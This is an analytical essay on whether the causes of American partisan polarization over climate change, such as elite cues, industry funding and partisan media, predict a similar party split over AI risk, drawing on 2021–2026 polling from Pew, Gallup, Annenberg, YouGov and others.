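# Do the causes of climate polarization predict a partisan split over AI risk in the United States?

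## How climate opinion split by party, and what it takes to test the causes on AI

Climate change divides Americans by party more sharply than almost any other issue, and the division is fairly recent. In *A Cooling Climate for Change*, Guber (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. In 1990, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally worried about global warming. By 2010, it divided them more than any other national problem on Gallup's list, including unemployment, health care and illegal immigration.

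Artificial intelligence (AI) has since become a political issue too. People associate it with dangers ranging from lost jobs and fraud to systems that humans can no longer control, and legislators disagree about how strictly to regulate it. Many pollsters still find little difference between the parties on these dangers, but several found large differences in 2026, with Democrats more worried. One way to judge how opinion on AI will develop is to look for evidence that the causes researchers credit for the climate split are also present for AI.

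### Sorting and polarization

The partisan gap on a survey question is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. In everyday speech, "polarized" covers two different processes. Partisan sorting happens when opinions on an issue become more aligned with party, whether or not anyone's opinion becomes more extreme. Polarization happens when opinions move towards opposite extremes, which can occur within each party as easily as between them.

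Suppose 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans rate some danger from 0 to 10.

| | Democrats | Republicans | National average | Partisan gap (share answering above 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 50 answer 4, 50 answer 6 | 50 answer 4, 50 answer 6 | 5 | 0 points |
| Sorted | 20 answer 4, 80 answer 6 | 80 answer 4, 20 answer 6 | 5 | 60 points |
| Polarized but unsorted | 50 answer 0, 50 answer 10 | 50 answer 0, 50 answer 10 | 5 | 0 points |

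When the public sorts, the national totals stay the same, with 100 people still answering 4 and 100 still answering 6. A pollster who published only national figures would report no change.

The political scientist Morris Fiorina uses similar tables to argue that the American public has mostly sorted. In *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, he writes that the moderate middle has not shrunk since the 1970s but no longer fits in either party. Voters sort by changing their views to fit their party or by changing party to fit their views. The electorate also sorts when older voters die and younger ones with more consistent views replace them. The research he cites suggests that people change their views more often than their party, with abortion a possible exception. If that is right, people should sort quite easily on a new subject where few hold firm views, once the parties take sides.

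Some scholars think the distinction between sorting and polarization is overstated. Government Executive's *What If the Pundits Are Right After All* (2013), a reply to Fiorina, treats them as parts of one phenomenon because American voters have sorted and polarized together. Fiorina cites one analysis that found the two about equally important by 2008, after decades in which sorting dominated. "Climate polarization" commonly refers to both, and the climate figures include some of each.

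### The climate record from 1997 to 2026

Gallup has repeated several questions about global warming since 1997. One asks when its effects will begin, and the table gives the percentage of respondents who said the effects had already begun.

| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48 | 46 | 47 | −1 |
| 2008 | 61 | 76 | 41 | 35 |
| 2021 | 59 | 82 | 29 | 53 |
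| 2026 | 61 | 82 | 28 | 54 |

The figures for 1997 and 2008 come from Dunlap, in *Climate-Change Views*, and the latest from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Gallup (2021) also gives a gap of 13 points for 2001 and 37 points for 2016. The gap therefore grew unevenly. It opened between 1997 and 2008, was almost the same in 2016, and then widened by 16 points by 2021. The one-point increase since then is too small to be meaningful. Branch (2026), in *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup*, reports a margin of error of plus or minus 4 points for the full sample of 1,000 adults in the 2026 poll, and the margin is larger for each party.

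On this question, Democrats rose 36 points between 1997 and 2026 while Republicans fell 19, so explaining why Republicans came to doubt climate change accounts for only about a third of the growth in the gap. Republicans account for about two-thirds of the growth on another Gallup question, about whether the news exaggerates the seriousness of global warming. The share who think it does rose from 34% to 71% among Republicans and fell from 23% to 3% among Democrats.

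That question about the news is also the closest real case to the sorted row in the made-up example. Nationally, 31% of adults called the coverage exaggerated in 1997 and 32% did in 2026, although the figure moved in between and was 41% as recently as 2025. From 1997 to 2026, the gap between the parties grew from 11 points to 68.

Climate opinion also shows signs of polarization in the stricter, statistical sense. *Putting the affect into affective polarisation* defines a population as polarized to the degree that its answers form two peaks. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 44% of adults worried "a great deal" about global warming and 23% "not at all", while just 12% worried "only a little". The share of Republicans who say the effects will never happen, the most extreme answer on offer, rose from 23% in 2021 to 36% in 2026.

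The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. Even in 1997, when the parties agreed on whether warming had begun, Democrats were 15 points more likely than Republicans to expect a serious threat in their own lifetimes. Pew Research Center figures in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) show the same broad split, with 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans saying the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. That gap has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, while Gallup reports independents separately, so the two series should not be combined into one trend line.

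Another 2026 survey, by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, found a partisan gap of only 34 points on human causes. NCSE's *Acceptance of human-driven climate change remains steady in the U.S. population* explains that the pollsters asked only people who had already said that climate change is happening, and offered "about equally" human and natural as an answer. These choices can produce a smaller gap without any change in opinion, because the filter removes many of the firmest doubters and the middle option lets others avoid choosing between human and natural causes.

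Opinion on AI risk includes views on how dangerous AI is, how fast it should advance and how strictly government should regulate it. These need to be measured separately, because the parties could differ on one without differing on another. On climate, the parties are 56 points apart in Kennedy and Pula's figures on whether the federal government is doing too little, but 38 points apart on taking part in international efforts, which 54% of Republicans support.

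Salience is the weight that voters give an issue when they think about politics or vote. People can express concern about an issue that hardly affects their vote. Deiseroth (2026), who has run the progressive polling firm Data for Progress, criticizes climate polling on these grounds in *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one*. Deiseroth argues that most voters say they are concerned, but climate is not a salient issue for the general electorate, young voters or voters in battleground races.

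One more pattern can pass for sorting. Voters tend to worry more about a matter when the other party holds the presidency, a tendency called the White House effect. Gallup's *A Steady Six in 10 Say Global Warming's Effects Have Begun* gives the share of Democrats who worried a great deal about global warming:

- 57% in 2016, under Barack Obama
- 66% in 2017, after Donald Trump took office
- 78% in 2020
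- 68% at the start of Joe Biden's presidency
- 65% in 2023

The share of Democrats who said the effects of climate change had begun did not follow the same cycle. It was 85% in 2023, matching the record. Republicans did not show the opposite cycle, and grew less worried over the same period. The change of president therefore seems to explain part of the Democrats' alarm, but little of the long divergence in what the parties believe. Nobody can yet separate the effect of who is president from a lasting divergence in the large partisan gaps on AI in 2026, because all of them arose under a Republican president.

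### The five proposed drivers

Researchers have proposed many causes for the partisan split over climate change. Five have plausible counterparts in the politics of AI, and each can be tested as a "driver" of a similar split over AI risk.

- Party leaders took opposing positions on climate and so sent out elite cues, signals from prominent partisans that tell supporters which position is theirs.
- Coal, oil and gas companies faced large and concentrated losses from limits on emissions, which gave them a reason to pay for opposition.
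- Partisan media gave liberal and conservative audiences different accounts of the science and of what was at stake.
- Opponents of climate policy used populist framing, which presents an issue as ordinary people against a self-serving elite.
- Democrats gained early issue ownership, the public's settled belief that one party cares more about an issue or handles it better.

In practice, these drivers overlap and are hard to separate. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) describes oil and coal companies helping to fund conservative think tanks, the think tanks promoting dissenting scientists, news outlets giving those scientists airtime, and Republicans in Congress taking up the scientists' claims.

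### What it means for a driver to predict sorting

A driver predicts partisan sorting if it was present before the gap appeared, pushed in the direction opinion moved, and was weaker where no gap appeared.

A cause of climate polarization counts as present for AI only if it takes the form the theory requires. A single senator's speech about AI is hardly a party cue, and an industry that spends heavily on both parties differs from one that backs a single side.

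Timing matters because politicians and broadcasters follow their audiences as well as lead them, so a leader who takes a position after voters have divided explains little about the division. But the delay between cause and effect can be long. Fiorina gives the example of abortion, where delegates to the two parties' conventions had begun to diverge before the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, but Democratic and Republican voters began to separate only after 1992. If a driver of polarization is present on AI but there is no partisan gap, it may need more time. Still, a theory that allows unlimited time can't be disproved, so its defenders should say in advance how long they would wait for a gap to appear.

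To explain a partisan gap, a driver must push opinion in the direction of that gap. This condition is the easiest to forget in the climate case, because all five drivers made Republicans less worried, Democrats more worried, or both. On AI, a force that should make Republicans the more worried party cannot explain a gap in which Democrats are more worried. A driver can also be strong without moving the parties apart. Guber draws on the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that the public's response stays largely non-ideological while elites agree and becomes ideological once they divide along party lines. If Zaller is right, loud warnings from the leaders of both parties would raise concern without dividing the public by party.

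The test needs cases without a gap because cases that all have one can't show whether the supposed causes are just as common where there is none. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) demonstrates this general problem in comparative research with economic growth. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast and all repressed or co-opted their labor unions, and many concluded that controlling labor helps growth. Geddes scored labor repression across the developing world, including in slow-growing countries. Within East Asia, repression statistically accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In the wider sample it accounted for 7%, and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often as fast-growing ones.

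Lists of the causes of climate polarization have the same weakness, because their compilers started with an issue that had already split. Many industries have money at stake in Washington, and partisan media cover almost everything. If a cause was just as strong on issues where Democrats and Republicans still agree, it explains less than it seems to. The useful comparisons for AI are with the years and survey questions where the partisan gap stayed small.

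A driver that meets all four conditions may still not be the cause, because something else may have changed at the same time. If a partisan gap opens on AI without one of the drivers, that driver is evidently not necessary for partisan sorting, but it may still have contributed a great deal to the split on climate.

### Why climate alone cannot supply a law

Researchers know the climate case in unusual detail, but it is a single case with five candidate causes, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. All five may have been necessary, any two may have been enough, or party leaders may have caused nearly all of the split, with the other causes adding little.

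*Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies* (Bennett 2022) offers a way to judge how much we can learn from such a case. A "most-likely" case for a theory is one where the theory should succeed if it succeeds anywhere, so success there is weak evidence that the theory applies broadly. Climate looks like a most-likely case for each of the five drivers, because all five were present and pushed the same way. Anyone who believed in just one of them would have expected the split.

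Bennett still sees a use for single cases. Researchers can trace the steps by which a cause produced its effect, then ask whether the conditions for those steps exist elsewhere. The most informative new case is one where the theories predict different outcomes. If one driver pushed modestly towards a partisan gap on AI, against strong forces the other way, and the gap appeared, the case for that driver would be considerably stronger. If all five pushed towards a gap, as they did on climate, and the parties stayed close, the case for each would be weaker.

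Another reason for caution is that people can learn from earlier cases. Bennett notes that such learning breaks an assumption behind many statistical generalizations, that what happens in one case does not affect the next. The politicians, companies and campaigners now arguing over AI can learn from the climate fight and try to repeat it or avoid it.

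## Three views on whether AI risk will follow climate

Writers on the politics of AI disagree about whether its risks will divide the parties as climate change did. Some expect a split as soon as enough voters care, because American parties take up any issue that matters to voters. Others think AI divides each party internally, so neither can take a clear side. A third group thinks the outcome still depends on which politicians AI companies and AI safety advocates choose as allies, and how early.

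### Parties absorb the issues that voters care about

In Axios's 2017 article *Could robots make us even more polarized?*, the Georgetown political scientist Hans Noel said that most new issues end up in partisan or ideological fights and that the rest "remain unexciting to everyone". If he is right, early agreement between the parties on AI mostly showed that few voters cared about it yet.

Noel did not say which party would take which side, and pointed out that a new policy might have winners and losers in both parties. Dan Kahan, a Yale professor who studies how people perceive risks, told Axios that concern about AI was slightly higher among conservatives, but called AI a "wild card". A prediction that allows a split in either direction is harder to refute than a prediction that one particular party will be more worried.

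One reason to expect a split is that each party already has a general position it can apply to AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *How AI could drive 2026 midterm elections* (2025) quotes an essay by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who write about technology and democracy. They observed that Republicans were casting doubt on any regulation of the AI industry, while Democrats stressed consumer protection and resisted concentrated corporate power, and they saw these as the parties' historical positions on technology. A voter with a view on regulating business can therefore pick a side without learning much about AI.

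Writers on AI safety forums have reached similar conclusions. One expects AI safety to be a partisan issue by 2028, whatever its advocates do, because more voters will care about it. Another expects a split based on economic interests, because educated professionals, who lean Democratic, could lose work to AI, while business owners, who lean Republican, could use it to cut costs.

The parties seem to have begun taking up the issue. *How new issues become polarized* describes AI policy as moving from bipartisan cooperation to greater dispute since 2022. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Democrats are using anxiety about AI to rally support for the next presidential race.

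*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed study of the public beliefs that parties could use to mobilize voters. By causal beliefs they mean people's own theories of how AI changes the economy and who wins or loses. They argue that politicians mobilize voters most easily with messages that fit these beliefs. They say earlier waves of automation caused little direct backlash because populist parties blamed the lost jobs on trade, offshoring and migration. They think AI will be easier to politicize because it also threatens well-paid office workers and because parties have seen how many votes the backlash against trade won.

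The polling company YouGov surveyed 3,025 Americans and 3,031 Canadians in November 2023. Respondents watched a short video about generative AI and read about a company that used it. They then predicted how AI would affect the company's profits, the demand for its products, their quality and their price. Four more questions covered workers' skills, wages, hiring and inequality within occupations.

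The researchers grouped the respondents by latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding hidden groups behind a pattern of answers. Someone who expects AI to lower wages will probably expect it to reduce hiring too. The method looks for groups within which such links disappear, so that among members of the same group, a person's answer about wages doesn't help predict their answer about hiring. It then estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group. The researchers have to choose the number of groups, and they settled on four partly because adding more improved the fit less and less.

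| Group | Share of respondents | What members expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Companies profit, but AI replaces workers' skills, lowers wages and hiring, and brings worse products at higher prices |
| Complementers | 33.5% | Workers become better at their jobs, and products and profits improve, though prices rise and hiring falls |
| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | AI makes little difference to any part of the economy |

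In the United States, Substituters were significantly more likely than Complementers to report having voted for Donald Trump in 2020, and significantly less likely to report having voted for Joe Biden. The same was true of Skeptics, who expect little from AI either way. The pattern in 2023 may therefore reflect Democratic enthusiasm for AI as much as Republican fear of it. Beliefs about AI were related to party but were far from cleanly divided along party lines. The groups agreed more on policy. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular measures in all four groups, although Substituters supported taxing and regulating AI and reducing immigration more than Complementers did.

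This study supports the view that AI can become partisan, but it also shows that people's beliefs only weakly determine which party takes which side. In Canada, Substituters leaned towards the left-wing, union-friendly New Democratic Party, so the same fear about jobs went with the left there and with the right in the other country.

The American pattern also looks unstable. In *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024), the same team described Democrats as generally optimistic about AI even when it displaced workers. Since then the Trump administration has allied itself closely with the large AI companies, and Borwein and colleagues now call AI's partisan valence "far from settled". The Washington Times (2026) reported a poll in which OpenAI's favorability score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024.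 If the parties are switching positions this quickly, voters' earlier theories about the economy can't explain which side they took.

The survey also covers only part of AI risk opinion. It asked about economic effects but not about privacy, security, misinformation or the fear that humans will lose control of AI systems. And it predates nearly all of the political conflict over AI.

### AI divides each party internally

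Borwein and colleagues end by pointing out that Republican leaders promote AI while a large share of their voters see it as a threat to jobs, and that nobody knows how long this conflict can last. Some analysts think both parties have a version of it, and that it will keep AI from becoming a normal partisan issue.

In *AIPolitics 18*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders explains this with a map. Its horizontal axis runs from left to right on economics, and its vertical axis runs from socially liberal at the top to socially conservative at the bottom. In 1960, a line separating the two parties' coalitions would have been almost vertical, because the parties differed mainly over economics. By 2024 it was nearly horizontal, with cosmopolitans, many of them college graduates, on the Democratic side and populists, mostly without degrees, on the Republican side. Saunders draws the dispute over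 AI as a new line at right angles to the 2024 line, which creates four camps.

| | Wary of AI | Friendly to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Antitrust lawyers and former regulators, labor unions | Center-left technology groups, some donors and state politicians |
| Republicans | Economic nationalists, supporters of child-safety laws, part of Trump's base | Venture capitalists, the Trump administration |

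Both parties have a populist camp that is wary of AI, and the two camps make similar complaints about corporate power, surveillance and lost jobs. A leader who takes a side offends either these populists or the party's technology-friendly donors. If leaders within a party contradict each other, their supporters get no clear cue. On climate, by contrast, the leaders within each party came to take nearly the same public position.

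Others also find that views on AI cut across party lines. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, identifies six groups in AI politics, with populists on both the left and the right. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that AI is creating alliances between the parties and divisions within them. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, goes further and suggests that AI might make the country less polarized, at the risk of a new groupthink.

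This argument is weaker because the camps are unequal. By Saunders's own account, AI-friendly Democrats are a minority among their party's policy experts, while AI-friendly Republicans run the executive branch. Suppose that 70% of prominent Democrats warned about AI and only 30% of prominent Republicans did. Both parties would be divided, but Democratic voters would hear mostly warnings from their own side and Republican voters mostly reassurance. That could be enough to split voters quite far along party lines. The two wary camps also want different things. Saunders notes that the Democrats have tried to block mergers, while the Republicans have targeted TikTok and the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

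Saunders also warns that the map describes politicians, donors and policy experts, not voters. Among voters, he does predict sorting. He contrasts two explanations of how the parties realigned after the 1960s. In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued that party elites took opposing positions on race and voters followed. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz argued in 1998 that the realignment owed more to voters switching parties. As the parties' positions became clearer, people with consistent views moved to the party that matched them. Saunders expects voters to do the same on AI, moving to the party whose leaders share their commitments on technology, jobs and regulation.

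In *AIPolitics 19*, he adds that he sees no new dividing line among voters, whose dislike of AI joins the attitudes they already hold. He and Abramowitz had found in election surveys from 1952 to 2004 that party identification followed people's ideology more closely than their social group. But Fiorina's point that people change their views more often than their party fits Carmines and Stimson's account better. If Carmines and Stimson are right, voters' opinions on AI will depend on what party leaders say. The two accounts differ on whether voters or party leaders move first, but in both, voters end up sorted by party. The crossed lines therefore describe Washington in 2026 better than they predict public opinion.

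Experimental evidence suggests that the public may be harder to divide than this implies. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read one of three invented political statements about AI and automation, or none. One statement was optimistic and promised to promote the technology, another was pessimistic and promised to protect workers, and the third gave both sides.

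Among participants who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements persuaded people without polarizing them, as each message had more effect on people who had started out with the opposite view. Support for the more extreme petitions fell, and reading either the optimistic or the balanced statement lowered willingness to sign any petition by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties had not campaigned on AI. Parties look for issues that divide voters, and this one seemed to bring voters closer together and make them less eager to act.

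This is good evidence that arguing about AI in public need not polarize people, but much weaker evidence about partisan sorting. The researchers invented the statements so that nobody would mistake them for a real leader's words, which means respondents never learned their own party's position. On climate, that information probably mattered most. The experiment also predates the large partisan gaps of 2026.

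### Allies and timing decide the outcome

Other writers think AI could become a partisan issue or not, depending on whether the people involved tie themselves to one party. A company that allies itself with one party gives the other a reason to attack it, and a movement whose only allies are in one party starts to look like that party's cause. Jeffrey Heninger draws a similar lesson from the history of American environmentalism, which he does not think was bound to become partisan.

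Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *AI & Jobs* that the Trump administration has aligned itself so publicly with technology executives that it will struggle to back away convincingly. Republicans can often answer Democratic economic populism by claiming to defend blue-collar workers against city elites. This is harder to do on AI, because Democrats can say that Republicans sold those workers out to the technology companies.

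Timing matters because politicians have little invested in a position before they take it. In an August 2026 interview with the podcast ChinaTalk, Leicht said that many policymakers in both parties were still avoiding the issue. He expected them to wait for polling after the midterm elections and to feel obliged to act in the next Congress. Advocates who agree that timing matters disagree about how to use the time. One forum writer advises AI safety groups to join liberal activists early, arguing that the left will want regulation anyway. Another advises them to keep the issue from being seen as belonging to any single group.

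Leicht proposes keeping parts of AI policy at low salience. He argues in *Seductive Salience* that once voters care about some aspect of AI, politicians attach it to whatever they already campaign on, such as jobs, child safety or the power of large companies. A policy's success then depends more on the economy and the public mood than on its merits. Public attention is useful for blocking policies. A coalition ranging from Nashville artists to the audience of a right-wing podcast helped defeat proposals for a moratorium on state AI laws, but its members can't agree on what the law should say instead.

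He therefore divides AI policy issues into two kinds. Some issues, such as large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs to AI, will become salient whatever anyone does or can't succeed without public pressure. For these he advises people to "ride the dragon" by preparing good policies that politicians will want to adopt when the moment comes. Other issues, including the regulation of the most advanced AI systems and international treaties, need so much precision that a clumsy version could do more harm than good. For these he recommends "borrowing some time", meaning that industry and the supporters of regulation should compromise early and quietly, and use their political spending to steer politicians towards other subjects.

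If Noel is right that issues stay out of partisan debate only while they bore people, this may be the only reliable way to keep AI bipartisan. Leicht, however, cares more about precise policy than party balance.

One objection to Leicht's proposal is that it keeps the public out of an important decision, and he admits that this troubles him. He argues that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution during their terms, and that voters can judge the results afterwards. He would give the representatives at least until the next presidential election to work without much public attention. Supporters of regulation also object that companies will never compromise unless the public forces them to. Leicht considers that a rational response to a stubborn industry, and he warns companies that refusing to compromise gains them a few months without rules but invites much worse ones later.

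It may also be too late for Leicht's proposal, except perhaps on the more technical questions. Gage cites an NBC exit poll from the 2026 midterms in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That probably overstates how much AI risk mattered to voters, since the question combined AI with data centers and people could name any number of other factors. Earlier in the year, Saunders noted that AI ranked well below inflation, immigration and health care in a Pew survey of voters' priorities. Still, Leicht himself told ChinaTalk that he could see basically no way for job losses from AI to avoid becoming a major issue.

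### Where the three views disagree

They disagree first about how large the partisan gap already is. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026) states that AI "is not a polarized issue", while other polls from the same year find large gaps between the parties. If the large gaps are real and last, voters have sorted by party on AI, however divided the politicians are. If the gaps stay small while more people vote on AI, it will be a clear exception to Noel's rule.

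The three views also differ on which drivers of climate polarization are present for AI. If the parties absorb the issue, Democratic and Republican leaders should be sending opposite cues. If AI splits each party, leaders should contradict their own colleagues about as often as their opponents. If alliances decide the matter, companies and advocates should have chosen their partners before the cues diverged, and public opinion should have moved afterwards.

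Something other than the drivers could also explain the shift. One possibility is the White House effect, since Democrats have reason to distrust a technology that a Republican president promotes. Another is that Democrats and Republicans differ in other ways, such as education and occupation. *The Politics of AI* reports, from Gallup data on workers, that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant with controls for education, and it reversed with added controls for occupation and industry. The study measured use of AI, not worry about it, but a gap in worry could have similar causes.

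The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a new project that will run four surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months. The surveys should show whether beliefs about AI are changing differently among Democrats and Republicans. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, announced it in June as a two-year project. On that schedule, it will end before the next presidential term begins in January 2029, too early to show whether Democrats' worry about AI fades when a Democrat is president.

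## How large the partisan gap on AI risk is

On most questions pollsters asked in 2026, the partisan gap on AI risk was 5 to 24 points, with Democrats more worried. The gaps tended to be small on whether AI will harm the country, and were larger on how serious the risks are and whether the government has done enough about them. In 2023, Republicans were more worried than Democrats.

### How Democrats became the more worried party

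Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The Republican share was about 15 points higher in both 2021 and 2023, as Tech Brew (2025) notes. It then fell 9 points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50%, and the gap disappeared.

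Most of the change after 2023 was among Republicans, whose concern fell 9 points while Democrats' rose 5. Over the whole period, Democrats' concern rose 20 points, while Republicans' ended only slightly above where it started.

Pew asked the question again in June 2026 and found 52% of all adults more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks that figure down by age but not by party. The national figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, but that is weak evidence that the two parties' levels of concern stayed close. Democrats and those who lean Democratic make up about 49% of Pew's weighted sample, and Republicans and those who lean Republican about 45%. If 62% of Democrats, 42% of Republicans and half of everyone else were now more concerned than excited, the national figure would still be 52%.

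Pew has published party figures for 2026 on another repeated question, about confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence, a gap of 16 points. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the gap had reversed, with 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats lacking confidence, a difference of 13 points. The presidency passed from Biden to Trump in between, so the answers probably reflect trust in whoever runs the government at least as much as worry about AI. Axios (2026) reported that company reputations changed in the same partisan direction over these years.

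### The polls by subject

Three of the pollsters in the table below recruit their panels by random sampling: Pew, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, and AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys four months apart, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives AP-NORC's September results.

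YouGov pays volunteers to answer its polls for the Economist. Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,549 adult citizens in May, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) also used an online panel for the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. The most recent party figures come from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. The trade-off figures come from *Trump and AI* (2026), a web poll of likely voters.

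The gap is the Democratic percentage minus the Republican one, so a minus sign means that more Republicans gave the answer.

| Answer | Source, date and sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concern and expected effects* | | | | |
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center, 2021 | 31 | about 46 | about −15 |
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center, 2023 | 46 | 59 | −13 |
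| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center, June 2025, 5,023 adults | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| AI will be bad for society over 20 years | Gottfried and colleagues for Pew, February 2026, 5,119 adults | 43 | 37 | 6 |
| AI will be bad for the U.S. over 10 years | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026, 1,330 adults | 45 | 38 | 7 |
| AI will be bad for the U.S. over 10 years | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | 41 | 36 | 5 |
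| Pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society | YouGov, May 2026, 1,549 adults | 59 | 46 | 13 |
| More anxious than hopeful | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 46 | 34 | 12 |
| *Seriousness of the risk* | | | | |
| At least somewhat risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025, 2,519 adults | 85 | 84 | 1 |
| Risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| *Pace* | | | | |
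| AI is developing too fast | YouGov, May 2026, 1,549 adults | 77 | 68 | 9 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow for AP-NORC, September 2026, 2,140 adults | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| *Rules* | | | | |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026, 1,330 adults | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | 80 | 58 | 22 |
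| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74 | 61 | 13 |
| *Trade-offs* | | | | |
| Safety should come before innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 80 | 73 | 7 |

No pollster appears to have published party figures on these questions since the midterm elections in November.

The Wisconsin survey is the main evidence for the view that AI is not a polarized issue. The report came out in the summer of 2026, but respondents answered in October 2025. That was before any of the polls that found gaps of 20 points or more, so the survey doesn't contradict them.

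Part of the dispute over the gap is about what "bipartisan" means. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) calls the demand for regulation bipartisan because majorities of both parties said the government had done too little. The gap on that question was still 24 points, among the largest in the table, so agreement between majorities of both parties is not evidence of a small gap.

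### Why the gap varies with the question

When nearly everybody gives the same answer, there is little room for a partisan gap. In the Wisconsin survey, about 85% of each party called AI at least somewhat risky for society. If 85% of all members of two equally large parties give an answer, the gap can't exceed 30 points, with one party at 100% and the other at 70%. "Very serious" is a stricter measure that separates people who are alarmed from people who merely accept that a new technology carries some risk.

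That can't be the whole explanation, though. Only 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans in the Wisconsin survey chose one of the two strongest answers, so a larger gap was possible, but the difference was under 2 points. Either the wording of the two questions matters in some other way, or opinion changed in the eleven months between the polls.

The partisan gap is larger on questions about government than on questions about AI itself. The Annenberg surveys are the best evidence because respondents answered both kinds of question in the same interview. In June and July 2026, the parties were 5 points apart on whether AI will be bad for the country and 22 points apart on whether the government has done too little to regulate it.

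In that survey, expectations of AI differed more by use and age than by party. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. That 25-point difference is five times the partisan gap. Among adults under 30, 47% expected harm, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Judgments of the government's record on regulating AI differed more by party than by age or use. Non-users and heavy users were only 8 points apart on that question, and no two age groups differed by more than 10.

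People's answers also depend on which government the question names. In March 2025, Pew Research Center asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted various authorities to regulate AI effectively. For the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats said they did, compared with 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats for the European Union. A question about regulating AI can therefore measure trust in the regulator, and someone who distrusts the regulator may still want strict rules.

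Navigator Research asked more simply whether people wanted more regulation, and the gap was 13 points. Another poll suggests that voters had still not applied their general views on regulation to AI in November 2025. In *National AI Toplines* (2025), the advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters what worried them more about regulating AI, and then asked the same about regulating business in general. On AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose the same answer. On business in general, the parties were 34 points apart on one answer and 40 on the other. If voters picked their side on AI from their party's usual position on regulation, as Sanders and Schneier's account of the parties would suggest, the gap on AI should have been closer to the gap on business in general.

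The gap also depends on the harm. In the summer of 2026, Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on six areas of life. The table shows the percentage of each party who expected a negative effect.

| Area | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 58 | 37 | 21 |
| Employment and jobs | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| Education and skills | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 57 | 45 | 12 |
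| Privacy and data security | 74 | 65 | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66 | 57 | 9 |

The gap is widest on the environment, where the parties were already far apart before AI arrived, and narrowest on privacy and children's safety, which both parties' politicians campaign on. All six gaps are larger than the 5-point gap on AI's effect on the country as a whole. On that general question, people can weigh harms against benefits, and about a third of each party said the two would be equal.

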